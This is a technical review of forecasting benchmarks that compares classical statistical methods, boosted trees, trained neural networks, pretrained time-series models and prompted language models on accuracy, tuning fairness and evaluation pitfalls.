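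The study gives firmer evidence on the published models. SCUM had a lower MASE than the small Chronos-Bolt on 12 of the 15 datasets, although Chronos-Bolt had trained on M4 data. TimesFM, the exception among the published models, beat SCUM by 17 to 25% on the monthly, quarterly and yearly M4 series, but its developers had trained it on M4. On the ten datasets from the other competitions, TimesFM had a lower MASE than SCUM on two, tied on one and had a higher MASE on seven.

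The results suggest that in 2025 a classical ensemble was about as accurate as a good pretrained network on low-frequency business and economic series, and better than most of the models then available for download. The study has no hourly data, where classical methods are weakest. It follows the M4 competition's convention of using a season length of 1 for the daily and weekly series, so its classical baselines did not model weekly or yearly patterns there. On the daily series, PatchTST and the Chronos-Bolt design both beat the classical baselines in scaled CRPS.

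The experiment with artificial series also helps show how much the comparison depends on training data. Adding these series to the 1.58 billion real ones lowered N-BEATS's scaled CRPS by 7%, from 0.116 to 0.108, and the other architectures improved by similar amounts.

### Macroeconomic series and the economists' own models

Economists who forecast inflation or employment rarely rely on AutoARIMA. They use models that draw on many indicators at once, and a pretrained model has to beat those to be useful to a central bank. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024, revised August 2026) compares these models with pretrained forecasting models, not chatbots, despite the title.

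They used 120 monthly American series on output, prices, jobs, housing and finance, starting in 1959. From December 1984 onwards they forecast every month, up to twelve months ahead, and re-estimated the econometric models each time. The main results stop in December 2019, before the pandemic. Two econometric models did well:

- A Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) predicts each series from the last six months of all the series. With 120 series, each equation has 721 coefficients, more than the 300 months in the first estimation sample. The Bayesian part pulls the coefficients towards simple default values to keep the estimates stable.
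- A factor model compresses the whole set of series into one common factor, roughly the state of the economy, and predicts each series from that factor and its own past.

Carriero and colleagues divided each model's root mean squared error by that of an AR(1) model, which predicts a series from its previous value alone. The table gives the median ratio over the 120 series at each of four horizons and the ratio for the worst series one month ahead.

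| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Worst series, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.158 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.103 |
| TimeGPT | 1.077 | 1.044 | 1.025 | 1.063 | 1.531 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.482 |
| Moirai, first version | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 1.001 | 1.436 |
| Chronos, first version | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 1.086 |
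| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 1.101 |

TimeGPT, which Nixtla sells, was worse than a one-coefficient AR(1) model at all four horizons. The first TimesFM and Moirai were about level with the econometric models at the median but made much larger errors on some series. Lag-Llama, which is not in the table, had more than seven times the AR(1) error on its worst series. Chronos-2 had the lowest median error at every horizon, 2 to 3% below the better of the two econometric models. This lead is much smaller than the gaps in general benchmarks, partly because macroeconomic series are hard to forecast and no method beats an AR(1) by much.

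Even this lead may come partly from hindsight. The BVAR for a forecast made in 1990 used only data up to 1990, while the pretrained models had been trained on data collected decades later, in some cases including the test series themselves. Since Carriero and colleagues could not retrain the pretrained models for each date, they gave the econometric models a similar advantage by estimating them on the full sample up to December 2022. Both econometric models then beat the AR(1) on most series at all horizons and were clearly better than Moirai and TimesFM. The experiment probably overstates the benefit to a pretrained model, because a BVAR fitted to the test period can adjust hundreds of coefficients per equation to those series. It still shows how strongly knowledge of the future can affect such a comparison. The experiment did not include Chronos-2.

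The averages also hide large differences between sectors. TimesFM's median error for housing series twelve months ahead was 45% lower than the AR(1)'s, largely because it predicted the collapse of 2007 to 2009. Its developers trained it long after the collapse, so it is hard to say how much of the gain was skill. For interest and exchange rates, TimesFM and Moirai did worse than the AR(1), while the first version of Chronos roughly matched it.

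Carriero and colleagues also combined the two kinds of model by fitting the BVAR, forecasting its remaining errors with a pretrained model and adding the two forecasts. One month ahead, this reduced the largest error ratio of TimesFM from 1.482 to 1.150 and its median from 1.014 to 0.980. The gain was largest at short horizons, where the two models had large errors on different series. The correlation between their error ratios rose from 0.07 one month ahead to 0.59 six months ahead, which leaves less for a combination to average out. Carriero and colleagues call the hybrid their most accurate forecast, but they built it with the older TimesFM and Moirai, and Chronos-2 without a BVAR has a lower median error ratio at every horizon.

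## Trained neural networks and boosted trees as baselines

AutoETS needs little more than a season length, but whoever runs the comparison must choose a dozen settings for a neural network or boosted-tree model. In several published comparisons, those settings changed the errors by more than the choice of network did.

### From a dataset to a trained forecaster

Neural forecasters learn from windows, each pairing a stretch of history with the values that followed it. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026), a survey of small forecasting networks, describes the usual procedure of sliding the window along the series one step at a time. With a context of 36 months and a horizon of 12, the umbrella's 120 months give 73 windows. Neighbouring windows share 47 of their 48 months, so the 73 windows contain far less information than 73 separate examples would. A context of 60 months would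 show the network five full years but leave only 49 windows, and a context of 108 months would leave one. A catalogue of 10,000 products multiplies these counts by 10,000, which is why such networks need many series.

Each training step takes a small random batch of windows, computes the loss (the error that training minimizes) and adjusts the weights slightly. A network trained for too few steps misses patterns, and one trained for too many fits noise, so developers stop training when the error on a validation set no longer falls. They split the data by time. For most long-horizon datasets, the first 70% is for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing. A hyperparameter search repeats training with different context lengths, learning rates and network sizes, and keeps the version with the lowest validation error.

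DeepAR first has to deal with products of very different sizes. It divides each series by one plus its average over the context and multiplies the forecasts back afterwards. Salinas and colleagues also drew training windows from large sellers more often, because there are few of them and the network would otherwise rarely see one. The loss measures how improbable the actual value was under the predicted distribution. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, each step costs, up to a constant,

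$$\log\sigma+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the network predicts sales of 20 umbrellas and actual sales are 30, its loss is 13.2 with $\sigma=2$ and 2.8 with $\sigma=10$. Because the loss is high when a narrow predicted distribution misses the actual value, DeepAR learns usable quantiles, which made it a standard baseline for probabilistic forecasts. The user also chooses the type of distribution. A normal distribution is a poor fit for a spare part with mostly zero sales, and Salinas and colleagues used a distribution for counts on such data.

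N-BEATS is used as a baseline because of its results on the M4 data. A year after the competition, when the outcomes were public, Oreshkin and colleagues reported errors 3% lower than the winner's. Their forecast was the median of 180 networks, with ten random starts for each combination of six context lengths and three loss functions. The contexts ranged from two to seven times the horizon, which for the umbrella would be 24 to 84 months. A benchmark that trains one N-BEATS network with default settings is testing a weaker method than the one that produced the M4 result.

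PatchTST subtracts the mean of each context window, divides by its standard deviation, and reverses both steps at the end, which helps when a series has moved to a new level. According to *TSFLab* (2026), a workbench for forecasting research, PatchTST's final layer is linear and takes in all the patches at once. With 512 steps of context, 64 patches, 128 numbers per patch, and a horizon of 720 steps, this layer alone has 5.9 million weights, so a long context needs plenty of data. Nie and colleagues reported squared errors 21% below those of the best earlier Transformers on the long-horizon datasets. They tried six context lengths for each of three main rivals and kept the best result, which made the comparison a tougher test of PatchTST than most.

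These long-horizon results use mean squared error (MSE) on standardized data, where an MSE of 0.25 corresponds to a typical error of half a standard deviation. Papers report it at four horizons, usually 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) objects that improving these few numbers has become an aim in itself.

DLinear became a standard baseline because it is simple. It has no hidden layers to size, and its main settings are context length and learning rate. On hourly data, a context of 96 steps covers four days, so the input doesn't include the same weekday in the previous week. A context of 336 steps covers two full weeks.

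For boosted trees, someone has to choose which features go into each row of the table, such as sales a year ago or whether there is a promotion. The forecast is the sum of all the trees, and tree number $k$ minimizes

$$\sum_i \ell\big(y_i,\;\hat y_i^{(k-1)}+f_k(x_i)\big)+\gamma T+\tfrac12\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{T}w_j^2,$$

where $\hat y_i^{(k-1)}$ is the forecast of the trees so far, $f_k(x_i)$ the new tree's correction for row $i$, $T$ its number of leaves and $w_j$ the value in leaf $j$. With $\ell$ as half the squared error, the best value for a leaf is the sum of the remaining errors in it, divided by the number of rows plus $\lambda$. Suppose the earlier trees were 30, 20 and 40 umbrellas too low in three promotion months that end up in one leaf. With $\lambda=1$ the leaf adds 90/4 = 22.5, and a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks this to 2.25, leaving the rest to later trees. The number of trees,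 their depth, the learning rate and the two penalties all need tuning.

The features matter at least as much as these settings. A tree treats all inputs above the largest value in its training data alike, so if monthly sales never exceeded 300 in training, it makes the same forecast after a month of 400 as after a month of 300. A growing series therefore needs rescaling or differencing first. Boosted trees became a standard baseline for retail data through the M5 competition of 2020, which provided Walmart sales data with prices and a calendar of events. The winner combined LightGBM models, and its error was about 22% lower than that of the best benchmark, an exponential smoothing method. Only 7.5% of teams beat that benchmark, although LightGBM was freely available.

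### One-layer linear models against published Transformers

In 2022, Zeng and colleagues compared three one-layer linear models with five Transformers designed for long horizons. The linear models were a plain linear layer, DLinear, which splits off the trend first, and NLinear, which subtracts the last observed value and adds it back at the end. On most of the nine datasets, the best linear model's MSE was 20 to 50% lower than the best Transformer's, which was usually FEDformer. DLinear used about 140,000 parameters to forecast 720 steps from the previous 96, while FEDformer used 20.7 million.

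Zeng and colleagues' result embarrassed researchers in the field because nobody had included such a simple model before. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) describes their linear models, DLinear and NLinear, as widely used baselines since then. But their comparison with Transformers had problems. The linear models received 336 steps of context and the Transformers received 96. Zeng and colleagues also ran only one of the five Transformers, Pyraformer, themselves and took the scores of the other four from the FEDformer paper.

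Their other experiments show how much these two choices mattered. One trained the plain linear model with 96 steps, and another reran FEDformer five times and averaged the results. ETTh1 is one of the two hourly datasets of electricity transformer temperatures.

| Dataset, horizon | Linear, 96 steps | Linear, 336 steps | FEDformer, copied score | FEDformer, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.376 |
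| ETTh1, 720 | 0.515 | 0.624 | 0.506 | 0.468 |
| Exchange rates, 96 | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.148 | 0.161 |
| Exchange rates, 720 | 0.763 | 0.964 | 1.195 | 1.122 |

On exchange rates, the linear model won clearly with either context length. With 96 steps, its MSE was 35 to 43% below FEDformer's copied score at all four horizons. On ETTh1, FEDformer was 2 to 6% ahead when both models had 96 steps. In the published table, the linear models lead by 13% on ETTh1 at the longest horizon, but that figure comes from NLinear, the best of the three, and the lead is 6% against the rerun FEDformer.

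Weather data falls in between. At a horizon of 96, FEDformer scored 0.217 and DLinear 0.176, a gap of 19%. Later papers that gave DLinear only 96 steps of context reported 0.196, so the longer context accounts for about half of the gap.

Copied scores did not consistently understate the Transformers' accuracy. Rerunning Autoformer on exchange rates gave an MSE 7 to 23% lower than the copied score, but rerunning Informer on ETTh1 at 720 steps gave one more than twice as high (2.720 against 1.181). These differences are larger than many of the improvements that papers report, so copied scores are unreliable.

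The unequal context lengths are defensible because each kind of model had roughly the length that suited it. Zeng and colleagues tested contexts from 24 to 720 steps. As the context grew, the Transformers' errors stayed level or rose, while the linear models' errors fell. They also shuffled the input values. On exchange rates, this barely changed the Transformers' errors but raised the linear model's by 27%, which suggests that the Transformers were hardly using the order of the values. PatchTST, a later Transformer, did gain from a long context. The linear models' results had revealed weak designs and weak comparisons, but they had not shown that Transformers cannot forecast.

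Many later papers gave every model 96 input steps to treat them all equally, although Zeng and colleagues had warned that linear models underfit on short inputs. Using the same length for every model is unfair if it suits only some of them. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025) identifies 96 as the input length at which most methods are compared.

### What remains after equal tuning

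The new architectures that followed DLinear usually won the comparisons in their own papers. In *Position*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) tuned and retested five of these models in the same way on 14 datasets. They tried 40 combinations of settings, including context lengths from 96 to 512, and stopped unpromising ones early. They then trained the best version three times from different random starts. The table compares each model's share of wins in its original paper with its average rank in the retest, where five equally good models would each average 3.

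| Model | Wins by MSE in its own paper | Average rank by MSE after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 50.0% | 3.21 |
| PatchTST | 87.5% | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer | 93.8% | 3.00 |
| iTransformer | 33.3% | 2.93 |
| TimeXer | 85.7% | 2.93 |

iTransformer's share in its own paper rises to 71.4% if the four ETT datasets count as one, which is how its developers presented it.

Small changes to the test changed which model won. iTransformer had the lowest average MSE over all 14 datasets, 0.57 against 0.71 for the next best, but almost all of that lead came from one set of brain recordings. Without that dataset, the four models other than TimeMixer averaged between 0.48 and 0.51. TimeMixer had trouble converging on exchange rates, where its mean MSE was about 33,700, and this made its overall average useless. On six of the datasets, the winner was TimeXer, DLinear or iTransformer, depending on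 which horizon was left out.

Brigato and colleagues also built iPatch, which combines iTransformer and PatchTST. It had the best average rank of the six models, but a Friedman test, which checks whether ranks differ by more than chance, gave a p-value of 0.95. A test with 14 datasets can miss modest differences, so this does not prove that the models are equally good. They reported one significant result, that iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, but this is weak evidence because the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057 and this pair had the strongest result of the 15 pairs of models.

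The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), covers eight models and about 5,000 trained networks and reaches the same conclusion.

Tuning made more difference than architecture. On the Weather data at a horizon of 96, it reduced DLinear's MSE from 0.198 to 0.168 (15%). Tuning also changed the rankings in the older TSLib benchmark, which Brigato and colleagues summarize. With the same settings for every model, iTransformer came first (0.342), followed by N-BEATS (0.371) and PatchTST (0.373). When each model was tuned separately, PatchTST came first (0.305), followed by N-BEATS (0.313) and iTransformer (0.317). Tuning cut PatchTST's error by 18% and iTransformer's by 7%. N-BEATS came second both times, yet the papers that introduced the later models mostly left it out.

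Even the linear models may have had room to improve. Huang, Xue and Darlow (2026) tuned linear forecasters by searching over settings such as how much of the context to use for normalization and how far series should share weights. The tuned models beat Transformer, convolutional and other neural baselines on six of eight benchmarks. That ranking would be reliable only if the neural baselines had received a comparable search.

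It therefore matters little which recent long-horizon network is used as the baseline. Omitting the newest one changes the average error by a few per cent, while skipping the hyperparameter search can change it by more than ten per cent.

### Test windows that disappear

Evaluation code also processes test windows in batches, and the last batch is usually incomplete. Much of the shared code for the long-horizon datasets used to discard that batch through an option called "drop last", which makes sense in training but not in testing. The number of discarded windows depends on the batch size.

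The hourly ETT data has 2,880 test hours, which give 2,161 windows at a horizon of 720. The influenza dataset, with 966 weekly values, has 193 test weeks and 170 windows at a horizon of 24. Discarding the last batch has the following effect:

| Batch size | ETT hourly, windows lost | Influenza, windows lost |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 17 (0.8%) | 10 (5.9%) |
| 64 | 49 (2.3%) | 42 (24.7%) |
| 128 | 113 (5.2%) | 42 (24.7%) |
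| 256 | 113 (5.2%) | 170 (100%) |

Test windows normally run in time order, so the lost ones are the latest and the furthest from the training data. They are often also the hardest to forecast if the series is drifting. If the 113 lost ETT windows had twice the average error of the others, the reported error would be about 5% too low. That is as large as the spread between the models in the retest by Brigato and colleagues when the brain recordings are excluded. Two models with different batch sizes would also be scored on different windows, and a developer could improve a score just by changing the batch size.

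*TSFM-Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of pretrained models, keeps the last batch because "drop last" would have discarded fewer windows for large models than for small ones. Its code starts every model at a batch size of 64 and halves it if the graphics card runs out of memory, so large models may run with smaller batches.

### Pretrained models against trained networks in TSFM-Bench

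TSFM-Bench, originally named FoundTS, compares 14 pretrained models with seven task-specific networks on 21 datasets. Six of the pretrained models adapt a language model. The task-specific networks include PatchTST, DLinear, iTransformer and TimeMixer. In the zero-shot setting, the pretrained models use no training data from the dataset. All models train on 5% of the training windows in the few-shot setting and on all of them in the full setting. Scores are the MSE averaged over four horizons.

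Li and colleagues report that the zero-shot pretrained models beat the fully trained networks on 10 of the 21 datasets. This count compares the best of seven pretrained models with the best of seven networks, each picked after the results were known. A forecaster has to commit to one model in advance. The published tables allow such comparisons with PatchTST:

| Pretrained model | Opponent | Datasets the pretrained model won |
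|---|---|---|
| Best of seven, zero-shot | Best of seven networks, full training | 10 of 21 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | PatchTST, full training | 5 of 21 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | PatchTST, full training | 5 of 21 |
| Timer, 5% of the data | PatchTST, 5% of the data | 13 of 14 |
| Timer, 5% of the data | PatchTST, full training | 4 of 14, and 2 ties |

Timer, a Transformer from Tsinghua University, did best of the pretrained models with little data. IBM's much smaller TTM won 10 of the 14 few-shot comparisons with PatchTST, and Moirai won 6. Two of TimesFM's five wins were on the Electricity and Traffic datasets, which were part of its training data.

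The last row of the table is the most useful for the umbrella chain. Across 13 of the 14 datasets, Timer with 5% of the windows was on average as accurate as PatchTST trained on all of them. On the other dataset, exchange rates, Timer's error was 48% higher. So the first generation of pretrained models needed much less training data but did not forecast more accurately than a network trained on plenty of data.

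For Li and colleagues, "5% of the data" meant windows taken at regular intervals along the whole training period. On the 15-minute transformer data, this is one window in 20, and since each window is hundreds of steps long, the sample still covers the entire history. A shop that opened last month has no such history to sample. When Li and colleagues used only the earliest 5% of windows instead, Timer's MSE on this dataset rose from 0.286 to 0.536. With the latest 5%, it was 0.334.

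To measure the contribution of pretraining, Li and colleagues trained eight pretrained models on 5% of the windows, once from their pretrained weights and once from random ones. The pretrained weights reduced the MSE by 12 to 26% on one electricity transformer dataset. On Weather, the reduction ranged from zero for MOMENT to 48% for Timer. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of pretraining, because a large Transformer with random weights is a poor choice for so little data. A small network would be the natural alternative, and DLinear had a lower few-shot error than Timer on 3 of the 14 datasets.

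The results with all the training data are harder to interpret. Timer did worse with all the data than with 5% of it on 11 of 14 datasets. On six datasets, Chronos had the same error to three decimals in all three settings, so fine-tuning apparently changed nothing. But in Amazon's own test, a fine-tuned Chronos had the lowest error of all methods. Li and colleagues used the same training recipe for models ranging from a linear layer to hundreds of millions of parameters, with the same starting learning rate and at most 20 passes through the data. They also reported the best result over two or three context lengths for each horizon. If they chose it by test error, this lowered the reported error of every model, especially those whose error varied most between context lengths.

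Even with this single recipe, DLinear had the lowest error of all 17 models in the full setting on three datasets (wind power, exchange rates and one set of plant measurements). The benchmark includes no classical local methods or boosted trees.

### TempusBench and an automated search for every method

Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026) argue in *TempusBench* that comparisons have been unfair to models such as XGBoost because nobody tuned them consistently. Their benchmark automatically tunes every method that has settings. It slides windows along each series and divides each window into context, training and validation parts. It then tries all combinations of settings, keeps the one with the lowest absolute error on the validation parts, and scores the model with those settings on later data. The 53 models include N-BEATS, its successor N-HiTS, an LSTM recurrent network, random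 forests and XGBoost.

The table shows win rates and skill scores for absolute error on tasks without covariates ("univariate") and tasks with covariates. Meta's Prophet adds up a trend, seasonal curves and holiday effects. A random forest averages the predictions of many independently grown decision trees.

| Model | Win rate, univariate | Skill, univariate | Win rate, covariates | Skill, covariates |
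|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex (pretrained) | 75.1% | 63.9% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 66.8% | 63.7% | 79.1% | 63.0% |
| N-HiTS | 56.2% | 43.2% | 7.5% | −1,256% |
| N-BEATS | 53.1% | 37.8% | 37.1% | −8.0% |
| ARIMA | 43.2% | 17.2% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Random forest | 43.3% | 12.4% | 34.1% | −25.2% |
| Prophet | 35.4% | 3.4% | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| XGBoost | 35.5% | −10.6% | No result | No result |
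| Theta | 21.7% | −64.7% | 3.6% | −3,626% |

On univariate tasks, pretrained models took the first 21 places. N-HiTS, the best of the trained networks, came 22nd, and TiRex's error was 36% lower than that of N-HiTS. On tasks with covariates, Prophet had a slightly higher skill score than Chronos-2 but a lower win rate. These tasks also supply the covariates for the forecast period, which helps any method that can use them.

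The benchmark has no run without the search, so it cannot show how much tuning helped, but TSLib gives a rough idea. Tuning there reduced squared error by 7 to 18%, which corresponds to about 4 to 10% in the size of a typical error. A gain that size could erase the original Chronos's 6% lead over PatchTST on in-domain data, where PatchTST ran with default settings. It would not erase a 36% lead, or Chronos-2's 22% lead over TFT in fev-bench. A fair search therefore determines how trained networks rank against each other and could reverse the pretrained models' narrow wins of 2024, but it leaves the newest pretrained models ahead.

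TempusBench is weak evidence for the size of that lead. Each univariate task consists of one series, such as 96 yearly values of American consumer spending or 221 quarterly values of German house prices. N-BEATS, N-HiTS and XGBoost were built to learn from thousands of related series, so these tasks remove their main advantage but not that of the pretrained models.

Several scores also look like software faults:

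- Theta, which won the M3 competition, did much worse than seasonal naive.
- Sundial, a pretrained model with a positive skill score in fev-bench, had an error more than 90 times that of seasonal naive, close to the cap of 100 that the scoring allows.
- The two versions of the pretrained model Time-MoE, with 50 and 200 million parameters, have identical scores in every column. Two different networks would hardly do that unless both were failing in the same way.

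Goktas and colleagues flag the extreme scores of N-HiTS, Theta and Sundial as failures that need separate discussion. Tuning a method's settings cannot correct errors in how the benchmark runs it.

### Where trees are missing

The Chronos paper, GIFT-Eval, TSFM-Bench and TS-Arena do not include boosted trees as baselines. TempusBench reports XGBoost only on the univariate tasks, which have no price, promotion or weather data for the trees to use. Its only tree method on the covariate tasks is the random forest, which performed worse than seasonal naive. That result is weak evidence about boosted trees with well-chosen features, because the quality of tree forecasts varied widely in the M5 competition.

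Fev-bench shows that leaving out boosted trees can make a pretrained model's lead over the baselines look larger. Under MASE, CatBoost was the strongest baseline, ahead of TFT, the best trained network. Chronos-Bolt's error was 4% below CatBoost's and 8% below TFT's, so its apparent lead would have doubled without trees. Sundial's lead would have grown from about 1% to 5%. Chronos-2's would have grown proportionally less, from 15% to 19%.

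Leaving boosted trees out of a comparison matters most for point forecasts on data with useful covariates and many related series, such as the chain's own sales. It matters much less for probabilistic forecasts, where TFT was well ahead of CatBoost. Computing time is another reason to include trees, since CatBoost was far quicker to train and run than TFT. A retailer deciding whether to adopt a pretrained model is also more likely to be replacing boosted trees than a Transformer.

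## Language models as forecasters and as baselines

A retailer could also paste the umbrella's sales history into a chatbot and ask it to forecast the next twelve months. Comparisons include language models in three forms. Prompted models continue the numbers as text. Adapted models have their inner layers built into a forecasting network. Agents call other forecasting tools and edit the results. A score for one form is little evidence of how well the other two forecast.

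### Numbers written as text

LLMTime, the best-known prompting method, turns a series into text and back. Suppose the umbrella's latest monthly sales are 180, 240 and 310.

1. It divides the series by one of its high percentiles, say 250, which gives 0.72, 0.96 and 1.24. Dividing by the maximum would leave no value above 1, and the model would then see no example of a number with an extra digit.
2. It keeps two decimals and drops the decimal point, so the text is 72, 96, 124. For GPT-3 it also puts spaces between the digits, because that model otherwise cuts long numbers into irregular chunks. Llama 2 already handles digits one at a time, and extra spaces make its forecasts worse.
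3. It asks the language model to continue the text, usually 20 times. A continuation of 110 becomes 275 umbrellas.
4. The median of the 20 values for each month is the point forecast, and their spread provides the quantiles.

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* reported that its method had the lowest or second-lowest absolute error on each of three data collections. The baselines were weak on one of them, Darts, which consists of eight single series. N-BEATS and N-HiTS were trained on only the first 80% of one series. The ARIMA baseline had to use at least 12 past values and one round of differencing, which ruled out the simple models that often suit short series. The Darts comparison did not include exponential smoothing.

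GPT-4, though a more capable chatbot, had a clearly higher error than GPT-3 on Darts, and the chat versions of Llama 2 did worse than the versions without chat training. The developers attributed this to GPT-4's handling of digits and to the training that turns a language model into an assistant, which tends to distort its estimates of uncertainty.

Later tests were less favourable. In the Chronos paper, LLMTime with Llama 2 had an error only 4% below seasonal naive's, or about 5% below without the six datasets that LLMTime skipped. Park, Lee and colleagues found in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* that small amounts of noise can break language models' forecasts. *Zero Shot Time Series Forecasting* compared four pretrained forecasting models with general models for text, sound and images on nine datasets. The forecasting models were best on most of them, though GPT was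 sometimes best.

### Language-model layers inside a forecasting network

GPT4TS uses GPT-2 to forecast without generating text. It normalizes the context, cuts it into patches as PatchTST does, and uses a trained linear layer to turn each patch into a vector of the size GPT-2 uses for a word. These vectors pass through GPT-2's layers, and another linear layer turns the result into the forecast. Training on the dataset adjusts only the two linear layers and a small part of GPT-2's weights.

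*Time-LLM* (2023) uses Llama with 7 billion parameters and freezes it completely. An attention layer in front of the language model expresses each patch as a mixture of vectors from the model's vocabulary. The model receives a short text describing the task and the window's statistics before it receives the patches. The paper claimed that this method beat the best existing ones "by large margins".

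Both designs wrap a language model in trained layers that could forecast without it. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT4TS, Time-LLM and a third method, CALF, which also uses GPT-2. They built three reduced versions of each. One removes the language model and passes the input vectors straight to the output layer. The other two replace it with a single attention layer or a single Transformer block, trained from scratch on the dataset. They left all other settings unchanged.

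They compared the versions on 13 datasets by absolute and squared error, for 26 comparisons per method. In their headline count, they credit the reduced versions with a win if any of the three beats the original. The last column below instead counts only the version with no language model, based on the published averages.

| Method | Any reduced version wins | Version without a language model: wins, ties, losses |
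|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 of 26 | 16, 1, 9 |
| CALF | 22 of 26 | 18, 1, 7 |
| GPT4TS | 19 of 26 | 13, 2, 11 |

When compared with a single reduced version chosen in advance, the language model loses less often, and GPT4TS wins about as often as it loses. This still supports the main conclusion, because a component that multiplies the computation should win more often than it loses. On the Weather data, Time-LLM has 6.6 billion parameters and took 50 hours to train, while the reduced versions have about 0.2 to 0.4 million parameters and took about two minutes.

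Time-LLM's own paper reports lower errors than Tan and colleagues found when they reran the model. Its published squared errors are lower than those of the best reduced version on six of the eight datasets that both papers cover. The rerun is the fairer comparison because all versions ran on the same code, but the finding that reduced versions outperformed Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons depends on it.

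The team also replaced the pretrained weights of CALF's language model with random ones and trained both variants on eight datasets. The randomly initialized variant did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, and no difference was larger than about 5%. With only 10% of the training data, CALF lost to a reduced version in 12 of 14 cases, while Time-LLM beat the version without a language model in 7 of 14 and lost in 6. Time-LLM's squared errors were about 10% lower on the two hourly transformer datasets.

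The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence on language-model components mixed and warns that an ablation which also changes the encoder or the tuning budget tests a different system. This objection applies only weakly to the ablations by Tan and colleagues, who kept the surrounding layers and settings. If anything, reusing settings chosen for the full model put the reduced versions at a disadvantage.

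Ansari and colleagues ran a related experiment on a much larger scale. Chronos uses the architecture of the language model T5, so they trained it both from T5's weights, learned on web text, and from random weights. For the larger models, training loss fell faster at first when starting from T5's weights, but ended higher. At every size, forecasts from the models that started with T5's weights were level with or slightly worse than those from three random starts.

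*Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* comes closest to a reply. It studied training with little time-series data and found that models starting from language weights kept improving long after randomly initialized ones had stopped. This is compatible with the Chronos result, because Chronos was trained on millions of series, enough to learn from scratch whatever the text weights might have supplied. A shop with a short sales history is closer to the low-data case, but it could also use a pretrained forecasting model, which has already learned from other series.

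### When the forecast depends on text

Tan and colleagues still see a possible role for language models in forecasting. They point to tasks that combine time series with language, and they write in their code repository that such models have great potential for using context. For example, if the umbrella shop will close for refurbishment next March, a model could learn this from a sentence of text but not from the shop's sales history.

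In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 71 tasks in which the accompanying text matters to the forecast. Most tasks use real data on subjects such as traffic, solar power and unemployment. They wrote the text by hand and sometimes altered the data to match it. In one task, the text states that a cash machine will be inaccessible for some days, and withdrawals on those days are zero.

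Their score, RCRPS, gives extra weight to the steps that the text concerns:

$$\text{RCRPS}=\alpha\Big[\tfrac12\,\text{CRPS}_{\text{in}}+\tfrac12\,\text{CRPS}_{\text{out}}+10\cdot\text{CRPS}(v,0)\Big].$$

Here $\text{CRPS}_{\text{in}}$ is the average error on those steps and $\text{CRPS}_{\text{out}}$ is the average on the rest. $v$ measures how far a forecast breaks a stated limit, such as a maximum stock level, and $\alpha$ removes the units. If the horizon is twelve months and a closure falls in March, March counts as much as the other eleven months combined.

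| Method | Receives the text | Average RCRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters, prompted | Yes | 0.159 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Yes | 0.274 |
| Chronos, largest | No | 0.326 |
| ARIMA | No | 0.475 |
| Time-LLM | Yes | 0.476 |
| Exponential smoothing (ETS) | No | 0.530 |

The text reduced Llama's score by 67.1%, which implies a score of about 0.48 without the text, level with ARIMA and well behind Chronos. Llama's lead therefore came from the text. GPT-4o had the best average rank of all the methods but a worse average score than Llama, because on a few tasks its forecasts missed by several times the range of the data. Time-LLM did badly even with the text, but it had been trained only on electrical transformer temperatures.

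The benchmark measures whether a method can use a relevant sentence supplied with the data. Its results are not evidence that a language model should replace Chronos, because no method that sees only numbers could have predicted that the cash machine would be blocked.

*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models with and without added context on 10,000 test windows from GIFT-Eval. The context is a structured description, derived from the actual outcome, of the trend, the seasonal pattern, the highest and lowest future values, and the position and size of unusual stretches. The table shows MASE relative to seasonal naive.

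| Method | Input | Short horizons | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | History | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Chronos-2 | History | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | History | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | History | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | History and description | 0.417 | 0.727 | 0.782 | 0.565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | History and description | 0.538 | 1.077 | 1.147 | 0.781 |
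| MoiraiAgent | History and description | 0.398 | 0.623 | 0.603 | 0.497 |

Given only the history, both language models did worse than every pretrained forecasting model, and over medium and long horizons they also did worse than seasonal naive. This was despite a design that favoured them, since Liu and colleagues kept only windows that leading pretrained forecasting models had forecast badly and limited the history to between three and ten times the horizon. The table includes no classical method besides seasonal naive, so it doesn't show whether either language model would beat a statistical ensemble.

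The description included the true maximum and minimum of the coming year, and it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 40.7%. A forecaster never has that information, so this figure is an upper limit on what good context could provide. Even with those values in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than seasonal naive over medium and long horizons.

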